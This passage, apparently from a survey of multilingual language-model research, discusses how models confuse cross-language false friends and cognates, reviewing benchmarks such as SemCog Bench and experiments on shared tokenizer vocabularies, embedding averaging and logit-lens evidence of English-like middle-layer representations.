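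Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia (2026), in *False Friends or Cognates?*, found a similar pattern in Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. They built six datasets of cognates and false friends, checked every item, and tested a wide range of models with and without worked examples in the prompt. Large recent models did clearly better than older ones, while small models struggled. Models tended to do worse when the two languages were closer. Most multilingual tasks are harder when the languages are more distant, so this result fits interference better than general weakness.

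### English with German, French and Spanish

Tanwar and colleagues tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They collected 420 word pairs for each of three language pairs and divided them into cognates, homographs, and translations that look different, such as *pot* and Spanish *olla*.

In the first task, the models had to label a pair of words "True" if they mean the same and "False" if they do not. Mistral, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were right on 94 to 99% of the cognates and 65 to 72% of the ordinary translations, but on only 25 to 37% of the homographs, where guessing would give 50%. Bilingual people also make slightly more mistakes on homographs.

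The models did worse on homographs with exactly the same spelling. The three Llama models each got 2.9% of the identically spelled English-German homographs, such as *gift*, right, and Mistral got 8.8%. On pairs that differed by a letter or so, the same four models got between 24 and 72% right. They also got every identically spelled cognate right. A program that only compared the two strings and answered "True" when they matched would have scored almost the same on the identically spelled words.

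BLOOMZ did the opposite, answering "False" to nearly everything. It was right on 90% of the homographs, by far the best score of the five, but on only 22% of the cognates and 10% of the ordinary translations.

The second task asked for the meaning of a single word. For Spanish *embarazada*, the model chose between a definition of pregnancy and one of self-conscious distress. For homographs, the wrong definition was always the meaning of the look-alike in the other language, while for other words it was unrelated. If look-alikes interfere, models should do worse on homographs. Tanwar and colleagues found no consistent difference, but in French the three best models scored between 5 and 11 points lower on homographs than on cognates. In Spanish, the three best models' scores on homographs and cognates differed by less than three points, and not all in the same direction.

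Something was probably wrong with the definition task. Llama 3.1 picked the right definition for 74% of French words but only 56% of English ones, although it learned from far more English than French. Llama 2 scored 20% in English, where guessing would give 50%. Perhaps the models had trouble with the answer format. These odd scores also weaken the paper's finding that a model's answers in the definition task did not help to predict its answers about word pairs. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that the models relied on spelling rather than meaning in the word-pair task. They may be right, but scores this noisy would predict little even if the models had relied on meaning.

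For the third task, Tanwar and colleagues put homographs from one language into sentences in another and asked Llama 3.1 what each word meant. One example is "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child." The sentence was originally about a balloon, but Spanish *balón* means "ball". With French, German and Spanish words in English sentences, the model gave the meaning of the English look-alike in 60 to 69% of cases. They count this as a successful correction because the English meaning fits the sentence. That is reasonable if the writer confused the two words, as she surely did in their other example, where the *balón* floats off into the sky. But children also get colourful balls, and if the writer meant a ball, the model made a sense error through interference.

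When English words appeared in French, German and Spanish sentences, the model kept the English meaning in 62% of cases, although the context should have led it to the foreign meaning. The model therefore usually chose the English meaning whichever language surrounded the word, as one would expect of a model that has seen the English words far more often.

### Arabic and Hebrew

*When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) presents SemCog Bench, the most detailed of the four tests, which is built from 1,858 pairs of Arabic and Hebrew words. Of these, 858 are true cognates, 364 are false friends and 636 are loanwords that both languages took from elsewhere, such as *sushi*. The false friends include Arabic *laḥm* (meat) and Hebrew *leḥem* (bread), which come from the same ancient root, and Arabic *kharīf* (autumn) and Hebrew *ḥoref* (winter).

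Arabic and Hebrew have different alphabets, so the two words of a pair share practically no tokens. In Tanwar and colleagues' material, English homographs shared on average 32 to 40% of their tokens with their foreign counterparts. Shared tokens therefore can't be the main reason a model confuses *laḥm* with *leḥem*. They may still cause confusion in other languages, where Škrjanec and colleagues could test their effect directly by changing the vocabulary.

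A linguist who speaks both languages natively checked every pair. A second one checked 149 of the cognates and false friends and disagreed with the first on 23 (15%). All but one of these disagreements were about whether the words were cognates or false friends. Two words count as cognates if they share at least one core meaning, but people can reasonably differ over which meanings are core, so no model should be expected to match the labels perfectly.

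The benchmark has two tasks. In the identification task, a model sees an Arabic and a Hebrew word and classifies the pair as a true cognate, a false friend or a loanword. In the sentence task, which resembles the one in StingrayBench, the model reads an Arabic and a Hebrew sentence and decides whether both make sense or only one does. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original sentences, so Liang and colleagues left the Gemini models out of the test. An annotator reviewed the sentences and changed about one in twenty. For the false friends, an annotator then translated each sentence into the other language and replaced the correct word with the look-alike. Doing this in both directions gave 728 false-friend items. Every other pair has one item, which brings the sentence task to 2,222 items.

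The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the sixteen models and for an imaginary model that calls every pair of words cognates and every pair of sentences correct.

| Model | Identification: true cognates | Identification: false friends | Sentences: true cognates | Sentences: false friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9 | 47.0 | 88.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3 | 47.8 | 91.5 | 50.8 |
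| Gemma-4-31B | 84.0 | 38.7 | 90.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 71.4 | 94.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.9 | 23.1 | 80.1 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 91.6 | 1.1 | 17.0 | 50.1 |
| Always "cognate" or "both" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The three strongest models got most cognates right in both tasks but only about half of the false friends. Specialised models did not do better. Jais-2-8B, a model built for Arabic, identified 96.2% of the cognates but 8.0% of the false friends.

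Some models did better on false friends in one task and on cognates in the other. GPT-4o was better at identifying false friends than cognates, but did far better on cognates in the sentence task. DeepSeek-v4-pro identified only 4 of the 364 false friends, but in the sentence task it got half of the false-friend sentences right and failed on most of the cognates. Knowledge of Arabic and Hebrew words can't change this much between two tasks with the same words, so the models' answering habits must account for a good part of the difference.

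### Habits of answering

The imaginary model in the table would get all 1,494 sentence items with cognates or loanwords right and all 728 with false friends wrong, for an overall score of 67%. Only four of the sixteen real models score higher: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemma-4-31B.

A model that takes Tagalog *pagi* to mean "morning" will find nothing wrong with the Tagalog sentence and answer "both". A model that understands the word but tends to approve of any grammatical sentence will give the same answer. A low score on false friends therefore doesn't show by itself that a model misread anything.

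There is a simple way to allow for such habits. Let $h$ be how often a model answers "both" when both sentences are fine, and $m$ how often it does so when one contains a false friend. A model that can't tell these cases apart has $h = m$, however fond it is of "both". The benchmark results do not give $m$ directly, but if the model gets a share $a$ of the false-friend items right, then $m$ is at most $1 - a$. It follows that

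$$h - m \ge h + a - 1.$$

Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100 gives the smallest possible gap in percentage points. For GPT-5.4 this is $88.7 + 57.7 - 100 = 46.4$, so it approved of both sentences at least 46 points more often when they deserved approval than when they didn't. The gap is at least 48.7 points for Gemma-4-31B and 30.2 for GPT-4o. These three models clearly detected many of the false friends. For Llama-3.3-70B the calculation gives −11.8, which is no evidence that it detected any.

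In the identification task, GPT-4o scored 71.4% on false friends and GPT-5.4 scored 47.0%, but the same sum gives them almost equal totals of 33.9 and 32.9. GPT-4o scored higher on false friends mostly because it was more likely to call any pair false friends.

Liang and colleagues also compared the two best models with some simple programs, using only cognates and false friends. One program, FastText, measures how close the embeddings of two words are. It got 61.5% of the false friends right, compared with 35.7% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 43.1% for Gemma-4-31B, and the researchers infer that language models rely too much on form. But FastText was much worse on cognates, and its total of 23.3 is below Qwen's 29.8 and Gemma's 32.0. A program that compares only the sounds of words has a total of 2.5, close to what a model that always gave the same answer would get. The language models were therefore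 using some knowledge of meaning, slightly more than FastText, but they were more inclined than FastText to call two words cognates.

Guessing "cognate" for unknown words may be a sensible policy. In this test, 70% of the pairs that were not loanwords were cognates, so always answering "cognate" would give 70% accuracy on those pairs, not far below Qwen's 76.7%. The words in every pair look or sound alike, so the results can't distinguish interference, where a model answers "cognate" because of the resemblance, from a tendency to give that answer for any two words.

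Some response patterns are unrelated to the words being tested. In the sentence task, the Hebrew model DictaLM-2.0 got about a third of each kind of item right, and its score stayed exactly the same when the researchers rewrote all the sentences in other scripts, so it was evidently choosing the same letter every time. Llama-3.1-8B did not identify a single loanword. The researchers also limited answers to 20 tokens wherever a model's interface allowed it, which left no room for written reasoning. This limit may have hurt models that normally reason before answering, and could explain some of DeepSeek's odd results.

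### Context, script and size

A strong model can usually tell whether two look-alike words mean the same thing when it sees them used properly in sentences, as it would in ordinary reading. When Liang and colleagues added an example sentence for each word in the identification task, GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 81.9 to 92.0%, Gemma-4-31B's from 78.5 to 91.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.9 to 89.0%. Some small models got worse, including Aya-23-8B, which lost 13 points. The example sentences were unusually helpful, because the researchers had told Gemini to make each word's meaning clear from the context.

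These improved scores seem inconsistent with GPT-5.4's 57.7% on false friends in the sentence task, where it also had context. One likely reason is that the model is given the two words to compare in the identification task, whereas in the sentence task it has to choose the sentence that makes sense and find the odd word itself. Someone who asks a model whether a comment is offensive won't point out the risky word either, so the sentence task is closer to real use in this respect.

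Liang and colleagues also presented the items in three other forms: with the vowel marks that Arabic and Hebrew writers usually omit, in phonetic symbols, and in Latin letters. Vowel marks made little difference to identification. Phonetic symbols lowered GPT-5.4's score by 11 points and Latin letters lowered it by 20, while Llama-3.3-70B lost more than 30 points with either. The drop with Latin letters would be expected if shared tokens cause confusion, because writing both languages in one alphabet lets the words of a pair share tokens. But models rarely see Arabic or Hebrew in Latin letters, and the unfamiliar spelling would lower their scores anyway.

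The best models did not do well across all three forms of the sentence task. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 79% to 33% with vowel marks, which is no better than guessing, and to 24% with Latin letters. Vowel marks resolve ambiguities, so they should have helped. Gemma-4-31B's answers suggest that the changes in spelling biased it toward one language. With vowel marks, it came to prefer Hebrew sentences. Of the 364 items where only the Hebrew sentence made sense, it got 315 right, up from 223, but it also chose the Hebrew sentence in 204 of the 364 items where only the Arabic sentence made sense. With Latin letters, it preferred Arabic. Software had added the vowel marks and converted the scripts, and its mistakes may have made some good sentences look wrong. These results reflect the effect of unusual spelling more than the effect of false friends.

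In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, identification scores rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters, then levelled off or dipped slightly at 32 billion. In the sentence task, Qwen2.5 improved a lot between 14 and 32 billion, whereas Qwen3 did best at 8 billion and dropped sharply at 14 billion. This drop is more likely to come from a change in how the model answers than from a loss of vocabulary.

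Newer models have improved more clearly. The score on false-friend sentences rose from 35.6% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 57.7% for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, while the score on cognates fell by only 6 points. The latest dated model in the test is Qwen3.6-Plus, from April 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably do better, so the scores in the table are best taken as a record of early 2026.

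### Odd sentences and ordinary ones

Even if perfectly corrected for habits, these scores would not give an error rate for ordinary text. Both StingrayBench and SemCog Bench place the false friend in a sentence written for a different word. In the test, everything around Tagalog *pagi* points to a morning, but Tagalog speakers who write *pagi* normally mean a stingray, and the rest of their sentence usually makes that clear. This makes the test harder than normal reading. A model could also fail despite correctly interpreting *pagi* as "stingray", if it treats the word as a writing mistake and accepts the sentence.

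Rejecting the sentence that uses the word correctly would be a more telling mistake. Gemma-4-31B seems to have done this less often, since most of its errors on false friends in normal script were answers of "both". The share of misread words in the first section's arithmetic depends on how often models misread false friends in sentences that native speakers wrote in the ordinary way. That rate may be much lower than the 42% of false-friend sentences that GPT-5.4 got wrong.

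None of the four studies tested value judgments, although some of their words would have suited such a test. The annotator instructions for SemCog Bench, for example, include Arabic *ʿazr* ("reprimand") and Hebrew *ʿezra* ("help"). A model that confused them could misread a report that a teacher helped a pupil as saying that she scolded him. The benchmark tests only whether models can identify how the two words are related, so its results don't show whether a model that gets this wrong would also judge the teacher more harshly.

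## What sharing tokens between languages does to meaning

To find out whether a shared token caused a model's mistakes about look-alike words, researchers can train two models on the same text with different vocabularies, because a model's answers alone don't show the cause. In one vocabulary, both languages use the same entry for a word, and in the other, each language has its own. Several teams have done this since 2023. Sharing usually helps a model apply what it learned in one language to another, sometimes enormously, but it can also lead the model to link unrelated words.

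### How languages come to share tokens

Byte-pair encoding counts adjacent pairs of pieces in a pooled sample of all the model's languages. If one pair occurs 900 times, always in English, and another occurs 600 times in English and 400 times in German, the method merges the second pair first because its total is higher. Strings that are fairly common in several languages therefore tend to be merged early, whether or not they mean anything. The piece *der*, for instance, occurs in English *thunder* and *order* and in German *wieder* (again) and *Kinder* (children), but it isn't a unit of meaning in any of them.

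Some developers use Unigram instead, which starts from a long list of strings and repeatedly discards those that contribute least to predicting the sample. In *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023) built vocabularies of 120,000 tokens both ways for six languages and found more overlap between languages with Unigram. They also point out that pooled vocabularies tend to favour uninformative strings that recur across languages over meaningful word parts from smaller languages. The tokenizer then splits a word from a small language into fragments, many of which also occur in English.

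Simple counts of shared tokens overstate how much two languages overlap. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, found 78,469 different tokens in a large body of English web text and 78,381 in its Spanish counterpart, with 73,455 occurring in both. Even English and Arabic, which have different alphabets, shared 57,084 tokens, and these made up 61% of the running Arabic text. A few stray lines of Arabic in the English text are enough to make their tokens count as shared. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) lists such lines, along with punctuation and rare tokens, among the reasons to distrust raw counts. A token that occurs 10,000 times in Arabic and once in English counts as shared, but its embedding reflects only Arabic.

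### Why *die* collides and *Gift* mostly doesn't

Most vocabularies store a common word at least twice, with and without the preceding space, and they store capitalised forms separately too. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) counted up to six forms of a single word. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, 3,784 occur whole in a vocabulary that OpenAI used in 2022, and these have an average of 4.2 forms each. The model learns a separate embedding for each form.

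Giving capitalised and lowercase forms separate entries keeps some homographs apart by accident. German writers capitalise all nouns, so the word for poison is *Gift* even in the middle of a sentence, where the English word for a present is normally *gift*. The German word shares an entry only with the capitalised English one, as in "the Gift Shop". The English influence on that entry depends on how often English writers capitalise the word. If the training text contains 100,000 English uses, 5% of them capitalised, and 2,000 German uses, the German uses are 2% of all occurrences but 29% of those that shape the entry *Gift*.

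*Die* has no such protection, because the German article and the English verb are both usually in lower case after a space and so use the same entry. *Subword Mapping and Anchoring across Languages* (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2021) gives it as an example, along with *also*, which means "so" or "therefore" in German, and *fast*, which means "almost". The article is one of the most common words in German and the English verb is much rarer, so the entry may reflect the German meaning more than the English one, even in a model trained mostly on English. This would match the experiments with bilingual readers, where the relative frequency of the two meanings mattered more than which language was dominant.

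Spaces also separate words from fragments. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) contrasts the *he* in "and he writes" with the *he* in "breathe", which have separate vocabulary entries because only the first follows a space. In a manual check of 100 such pairs, 53 had comparable meanings. This separation can fail in German, where writers join nouns together. *Schlangengift* (snake venom) contains *gift* in lower case with no space before it. If a tokenizer splits the word there, the model receives the same token as it does for English *gift* after an opening bracket.

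Some newer vocabularies could remove these accidental barriers. Land and Meister tested one that marks capitals with a separate code, so that *ash*, *Ash* and *ASH* can share an entry. In a model of English and German, this would let *Gift* and *gift* share an entry too. Models that used this vocabulary were slightly better at predicting English and Russian text, but not Korean. Its design draws on attempts to reverse-engineer the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models, so a similar design may already be in wide use.

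### An average of two meanings

What happens to the embedding of a shared token can be worked out for a simplified case. Suppose a token occurs 9,000 times in English and 1,000 times in German. Let $e$ be the list of numbers that would suit the English meaning best and $g$ the one that would suit the German meaning. Suppose also that each occurrence pulls the embedding $v$ towards the list that suits it, and that training settles where the total squared distance is smallest:

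$$L(v) = 9000\,\lVert v - e\rVert^2 + 1000\,\lVert v - g\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v = 0.9\,e + 0.1\,g.$$

The embedding ends up as a 90/10 average of the two meanings. To see what this does to a value judgment, imagine that one of the numbers stands for pleasantness, with +1 for a present and −1 for poison. The stored value is then $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. In an English text, the later layers need to add only 0.2 to reach the right value, and the word comes out as pleasant even if they add nothing. In a German text they have to subtract 1.8. If the context supplies a fraction $c$ of that correction, the result is

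$$0.8 - 1.8\,c,$$

which is below zero only if $c$ exceeds 0.44. A murder trial probably supplies nearly all of it. If *Sie hat ihm* supplies a third, the model is left with a poison that is mildly pleasant (+0.2). Other numbers in the list, such as one that distinguishes substances from objects, may need less correction, so the model could translate the word properly and still judge it too kindly.

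Real training minimises errors in predicting text rather than distances between lists, and recent examples can count for more than old ones. But the averaging is realistic, at least for older kinds of embedding. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) showed that the embedding of an ambiguous English word such as *tie* is roughly a weighted sum of its senses, and that a suitable method can recover the senses from the sum. Because an embedding has hundreds of numbers, $e$ and $g$ can point in almost unrelated directions. The German meaning then remains at a tenth of its full strength, and later layers can amplify it when the surrounding words are German. A model learns to do this by adjusting its layers after bad predictions following words such as *die* or *Gift*, so it has fewer chances to learn the correction for a language it has read little of.

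### Twenty-four bilingual models

Kallini and colleagues directly tested the effects of sharing tokens between languages. They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and trained four models for each pair. Each model was about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and processed 6.6 billion tokens of web text, with sentences from the two languages mixed together.

The four models of a pair read the same sentences, cut into the same pieces, and differed only in how the pieces were numbered. A vocabulary with $N$ entries gives every token a number $x$ from 0 to $N-1$. Kallini and colleagues chose a set $O'$ of tokens that the languages would share and renumbered the rest in the second language:

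$$x' = \begin{cases} x + N & \text{if the text is in the second language and } x \notin O' \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Their vocabulary had about 250,000 entries. Suppose *pie*, which means "foot" in Spanish, is number 4,000. If *pie* belongs to $O'$, it keeps that number in both languages and has one embedding. Otherwise the Spanish word becomes number 254,000, with its own embedding, and nothing in the model's input shows that the two words are spelled the same. This rule changes the overlap without changing the length of the pieces or their frequency in each language, which earlier experiments had often changed too.

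In one setting the languages shared every token that occurred in both, and in another they shared none. In the third they shared only the half of those tokens whose meanings were most similar across the two languages, and in the fourth only the other half. To measure similarity, Kallini and colleagues took 100 occurrences of each token from each language, ran the sentences through an existing multilingual model called XLM-R, and averaged the vectors that its fifth layer produced for the token. They then ranked the tokens by how close the English average was to the other language's.

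The "low-similarity" set is therefore the bottom half of a ranking, and most of it can't be false friends. Its tokens make up 67% of the Spanish text, against 19% for the top half, which is far more than false friends could account for. It presumably contains many common endings and fragments whose use differs somewhat between the languages. The two halves together contain only 60% of the tokens that English and Spanish share (22,103 and 22,101 out of 73,455), perhaps because the rest were too rare to rank.

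Kallini and colleagues first took the 500 tokens most similar in meaning and the 500 least similar for each language pair, and measured how alike the models' internal representations of them were across languages in the sixth of twelve layers. When the languages shared all their tokens, the representations of tokens with similar meanings were clearly more alike than the others, as they should be. The difference was much smaller when the languages shared none.

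When the languages shared only the dissimilar half, tokens with related and unrelated meanings were equally alike in Spanish and German. In Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, tokens with unrelated meanings were more alike than tokens with related ones, by 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations. These models had aligned words because they shared an entry, and that alignment persisted halfway through the network. Kallini and colleagues suggest that text in a distant language offers fewer contextual clues to counteract the shared entry. This is the clearest evidence so far that shared tokens can bring unrelated meanings together, although it comes from an artificial vocabulary in which the words that did match had separate entries. With an ordinary vocabulary, tokens with related meanings were closer in all six languages.

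They then trained every model further on two tasks in English and tested it in the other language. The first task was inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the other language, where guessing would give 33%.

| Second language | All tokens shared | Similar half shared | Dissimilar half shared | None shared |
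|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.59 | 73.99 | 74.55 | 42.67 |
| German | 69.44 | 69.98 | 69.30 | 35.01 |
| Turkish | 49.46 | 56.11 | 52.32 | 37.82 |
| Chinese | 63.29 | 60.42 | 55.87 | 36.35 |
| Arabic | 61.32 | 61.14 | 49.40 | 32.93 |
| Swahili | 48.24 | 49.26 | 43.49 | 33.75 |

Without shared tokens, the models did little better than guessing in most of the languages, while their English scores stayed between 75 and 79% in every setting. The effect was starker on the second task, answering questions about a passage, where the Spanish model found the exact answer 36% of the time with full overlap and 0.6% with none.

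The Arabic row offers the fairest comparison between the two halves, because they cover similar shares of the Arabic text (10% for the similar half and 8% for the dissimilar one). Sharing the similar half raised the score by almost 12 points more than sharing the dissimilar half. But many of the similar tokens were English words that Arabic writers had used in their own sentences, so the gain is weaker evidence about Arabic vocabulary than it seems. Sharing generally helped, except in Turkish, where the model with full overlap did worse on inference than either model with half the overlap.

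### Good scores and misleading words

These results don't conflict with the finding about unrelated words. Shared tokens align the model's representations of the two languages, so what it learns from English examples also applies to Spanish sentences. This alignment affects every sentence in the test, whereas a misleading word affects only the sentences that contain it. Suppose 2% of the Spanish sentences depended on the meaning of a false friend, and the model got them all wrong because of a shared token. It would lose two points and still be about 30 points ahead of the model without overlap. "False friends are not foes" is a fair summary of the task scores, but an average over thousands of ordinary sentences can't establish that sharing a token for *pie* or *die* does no harm.

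It's also doubtful that sharing tokens helps when the meanings really have nothing in common. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They then measured how much reading a fact in one language was worth when the model was tested on it in another, with 100% meaning that it was worth as much as reading the fact in the test language.

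English and Arabic scored 0.9%. When Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, keeping Arabic grammar and word order, the score rose to 12.6%. When they scrambled the dictionary, so that the languages still shared tokens but the meanings no longer matched, it fell to 3.0%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%, effectively zero.

Their most controlled test used two copies of English. When each copy had its own tokens, the score was −2.6%, again effectively zero, although the two "languages" had identical grammar and vocabulary. When both copies used the same tokens with scrambled meanings, the score was also −2.6%.

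In the experiment by Kallini and colleagues, by contrast, even the dissimilar half was useful. One likely reason is that the bottom half of a ranking still contains many partial matches, while a scrambled vocabulary contains almost none. The tasks also differ, since recognising a contradiction in Spanish may depend less on shared tokens than recalling a fact that appeared only in English training text. Either way, the benefit of sharing probably comes mostly from tokens other than false friends, which share an entry because they are spelled the same.

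### False friends that became easier to predict

The dissimilar half of a ranking is a poor substitute for a proper list of false friends. Škrjanec and colleagues compiled such a list for their experiment on Dutch and English by combining their own annotations with existing word lists. They then trained four small models. The first used a shared entry for every word that looks the same in both languages, the second only for cognates and loanwords, and the third only for false friends. The fourth used separate Dutch and English entries for everything except names and punctuation. Three quarters of the training text was Dutch, to imitate a Dutch speaker who learned English later.

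They measured surprisal, which is high when a model considers a word unlikely in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits, and doubling its probability lowers this by one bit. People tend to read words with low surprisal faster, so researchers use surprisal to estimate reading effort. The test sentences came from two experiments with Dutch speakers of English. In one Dutch sentence, *De beelden van de* ("The images of the") was followed by either *brand* (fire) or *kogel* (bullet), which has no English look-alike.

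Whenever false friends or cognates had a single entry, they were easier to predict than their control words. If the two meanings of *brand* competed, its surprisal should instead be higher than that of *kogel*. With separate entries, neither group differed significantly from its controls.

Frequency explains most of this. Škrjanec and colleagues found that a false friend was more predictable in Dutch sentences if it was common in the English text, even after they controlled for its frequency in Dutch. A model trained on many English uses of *brand* therefore gave a higher probability to the Dutch word *brand*, which means "fire". This influence of English doesn't look like an error because it makes a correct Dutch word more likely. It also reveals little about meaning, since a model can predict the letters *brand* after *De beelden van de* without representing them as a fire.

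In a test that bears more directly on meaning, they compared the models' representations of each word in 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences, taken from the twelfth and last layer. False friends were more alike across the two languages when they shared an entry than when each language had its own. The surrounding words hadn't fully erased the common starting point, much as in the averaging example. Some of the remaining likeness may reflect spelling or frequency, so it doesn't prove that a model interpreted the Dutch word for fire as meaning a trademark.

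The model that shared only cognates and loanwords was the only one to match the pattern found in people. Dutch speakers read cognates faster than control words and, in the other experiment, read false friends at about the same speed as control words. This model also fits BIA+, which gives false friends two entries. But the human result for false friends was only the absence of a significant difference, in an experiment with 32 sentences in the readers' native language, where the second language tends to interfere least. The researchers had also specified in advance which words were cognates for the model, which no reader knows at the start. The usual arrangement, in which every shared spelling has one entry, did not match the human pattern, so studies of bilingual reading that rely on such models may need to be re-examined.

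### Does overlap help or harm?

Researchers have disagreed for years about how sharing tokens between languages affects meaning. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) cites an earlier review that found conflicting results and recommended looking at each task separately. The best-known evidence of harm comes from Limisiewicz and colleagues, who compared three kinds of shared vocabulary with one in which each of six languages had its own 20,000 entries. On top of each model, they trained a small classifier with data in one language and tested it in another.

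Among English, Spanish and Turkish, which use the same alphabet, the model without overlap was the best at labelling parts of speech, scoring 41.9 out of 100 compared with 38.3 to 40.8 for the models with shared vocabularies. It was also slightly ahead at labelling grammatical relations. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because some tokens have different functions in different languages, such as *a*, which is an article in English and a preposition in Spanish. On other tasks the same model was far behind. It scored 48.6 at recognising names, compared with 55 to 60 for the others, and matched 28% of sentences with their translations, compared with 41 to 44%. Names are usually spelled alike in languages with the same alphabet, so a shared token is a good clue for recognising them.

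The harm was therefore small, and some of it may have had another cause. Giving each language a separate vocabulary changes where words are cut as well as which tokens the languages share, a problem Kallini and colleagues avoided with their numbering rule. The same problem makes a result from machine translation hard to interpret. Meyer and Buys (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Subwords and Cross-Lingual Transfer in Multilingual Translation*, tested a vocabulary designed to increase overlap when translating from English into pairs of South African languages. It did worse than ordinary byte-pair encoding in all six comparisons. The extra overlap may have hurt translation, or the altered word pieces may have suited the languages less well.

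Sharing tokens by meaning instead of spelling partly avoids the conflict. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis adapted an English model to other languages and let tokens share embeddings either when they were spelled alike or when their meanings appeared to match. Matching by meaning raised accuracy on inference from 70.0 to 74.2% in Spanish and from 45.8 to 62.3% in Arabic. The gain was much larger in Arabic, which makes sense because spelling offers few useful matches between different alphabets.

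*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, October 2026) found that even grammar depends on shared tokens. It studied sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where the verb has to agree with *dogs*, not the nearer noun. The models first learned a language from text that included such sentences, and then learned English from text without them. The researchers measured how much seeing those sentences first improved the models' choice of English verb forms.

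With full token overlap, the first stage of training raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when the first language was German and by 5.5 when it was English. When the two stages shared no tokens, both gains shrank to 0.8 points, even though in the English case the second stage used the same language with its tokens renumbered. Sharing only 1,000 tokens brought the gains back to 2.7 and 5.8 points. These gains are modest, and the scores were only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. For Russian and Japanese, the gains were smaller still and statistically uncertain. The models were also small, and the researchers had frozen most of their layers before the second stage, which may have made them unusually dependent on the vocabulary.

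If 1,000 shared tokens are enough for grammar, developers may not need to share the rest, and they could in principle choose 1,000 that mean the same in both languages. That weakens the argument that false friends should share entries because overlap is beneficial. But separate entries wouldn't remove all interference. In SemCog Bench, models also confuse Arabic and Hebrew look-alikes, even though the two languages share almost no tokens because their alphabets differ.

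## When meanings cross between languages without a shared spelling

Models can also mix up words that neither look nor sound alike. French *cravate* means "necktie", which is one meaning of English *tie*. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to list meanings of *cravate*. One of its answers was "thin cord", with the example *Il a utilisé une cravate pour tirer la selle du cheval* ("He used a necktie to pull the horse's saddle"). English *tie* can also mean a piece of cord, but *cravate* doesn't have that meaning.

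This is a lexical collision, in which a model treats two words from different languages as equivalents although they differ in sense or moral weight. Similar spelling can't have caused the error, because the English word that resembles *cravate* is *cravat*, which people also wear round the neck. So giving each language its own vocabulary entries would not prevent it.

Such a collision starts from a correct translation. *Cravate* and *tie* share one meaning, but the model also gives the French word some of the other meanings of *tie*. Claude Sonnet 4 did the same with Chinese *huochai*, a match for lighting fires. One of its example sentences was "There is an important football match tonight", with *huochai* as the word for "match". Only the English word links matchsticks to football games, just as only German *Gericht* linked *court* and *meal* for bilingual readers.

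### Signs of English in the middle layers

The usual explanation for collisions is that models process other languages in a form close to English. Researchers look for this with a method called the logit lens. To choose its next word, a model multiplies the list of numbers from its last layer by a fixed matrix $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer $k$:

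$$z^k = U h^k$$

The token with the highest score is the one the model would most likely have written if it had stopped at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of models trained on text that was about 90% English. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* ("flower"), and the model had to supply the Chinese character. In the first half of the layers, neither the character nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of English *flower* rose sharply, and the Chinese character became more probable only towards the end. The researchers found the same pattern when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, which required no translation.

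Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended this to whole sentences and newer models. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, its layers showed the English words *water*, *lake* and *sun* before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small words such as *du* and *le* didn't appear in English first.

They then had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the layers. The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret because shared spellings, such as *water* in Dutch and English, can't inflate the count. English equivalents appeared for 71% of the Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, more than any of the others, so broader training may reduce the reliance on English. Schut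 and colleagues point out that model size could also affect the results.

The lens only observes a model, so they also intervened. Subtracting a model's internal numbers for "hate" from those for "love" gives a list $v$, called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to a layer makes the model more likely to write about love:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

The researchers made such vectors for various topics from sentences in five languages. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. In a space neutral between languages, all the vectors should have worked about equally well.

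### English words or shared concepts?

These results don't prove that a model translates into English words. The lens can only show tokens from the vocabulary, so even a representation of flowers in general would come out as a word in some language. It also exaggerates small differences, because models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiation:

$$\frac{p(\text{English word})}{p(\text{Chinese word})} = e^{\,z_{\text{English}} - z_{\text{Chinese}}}$$

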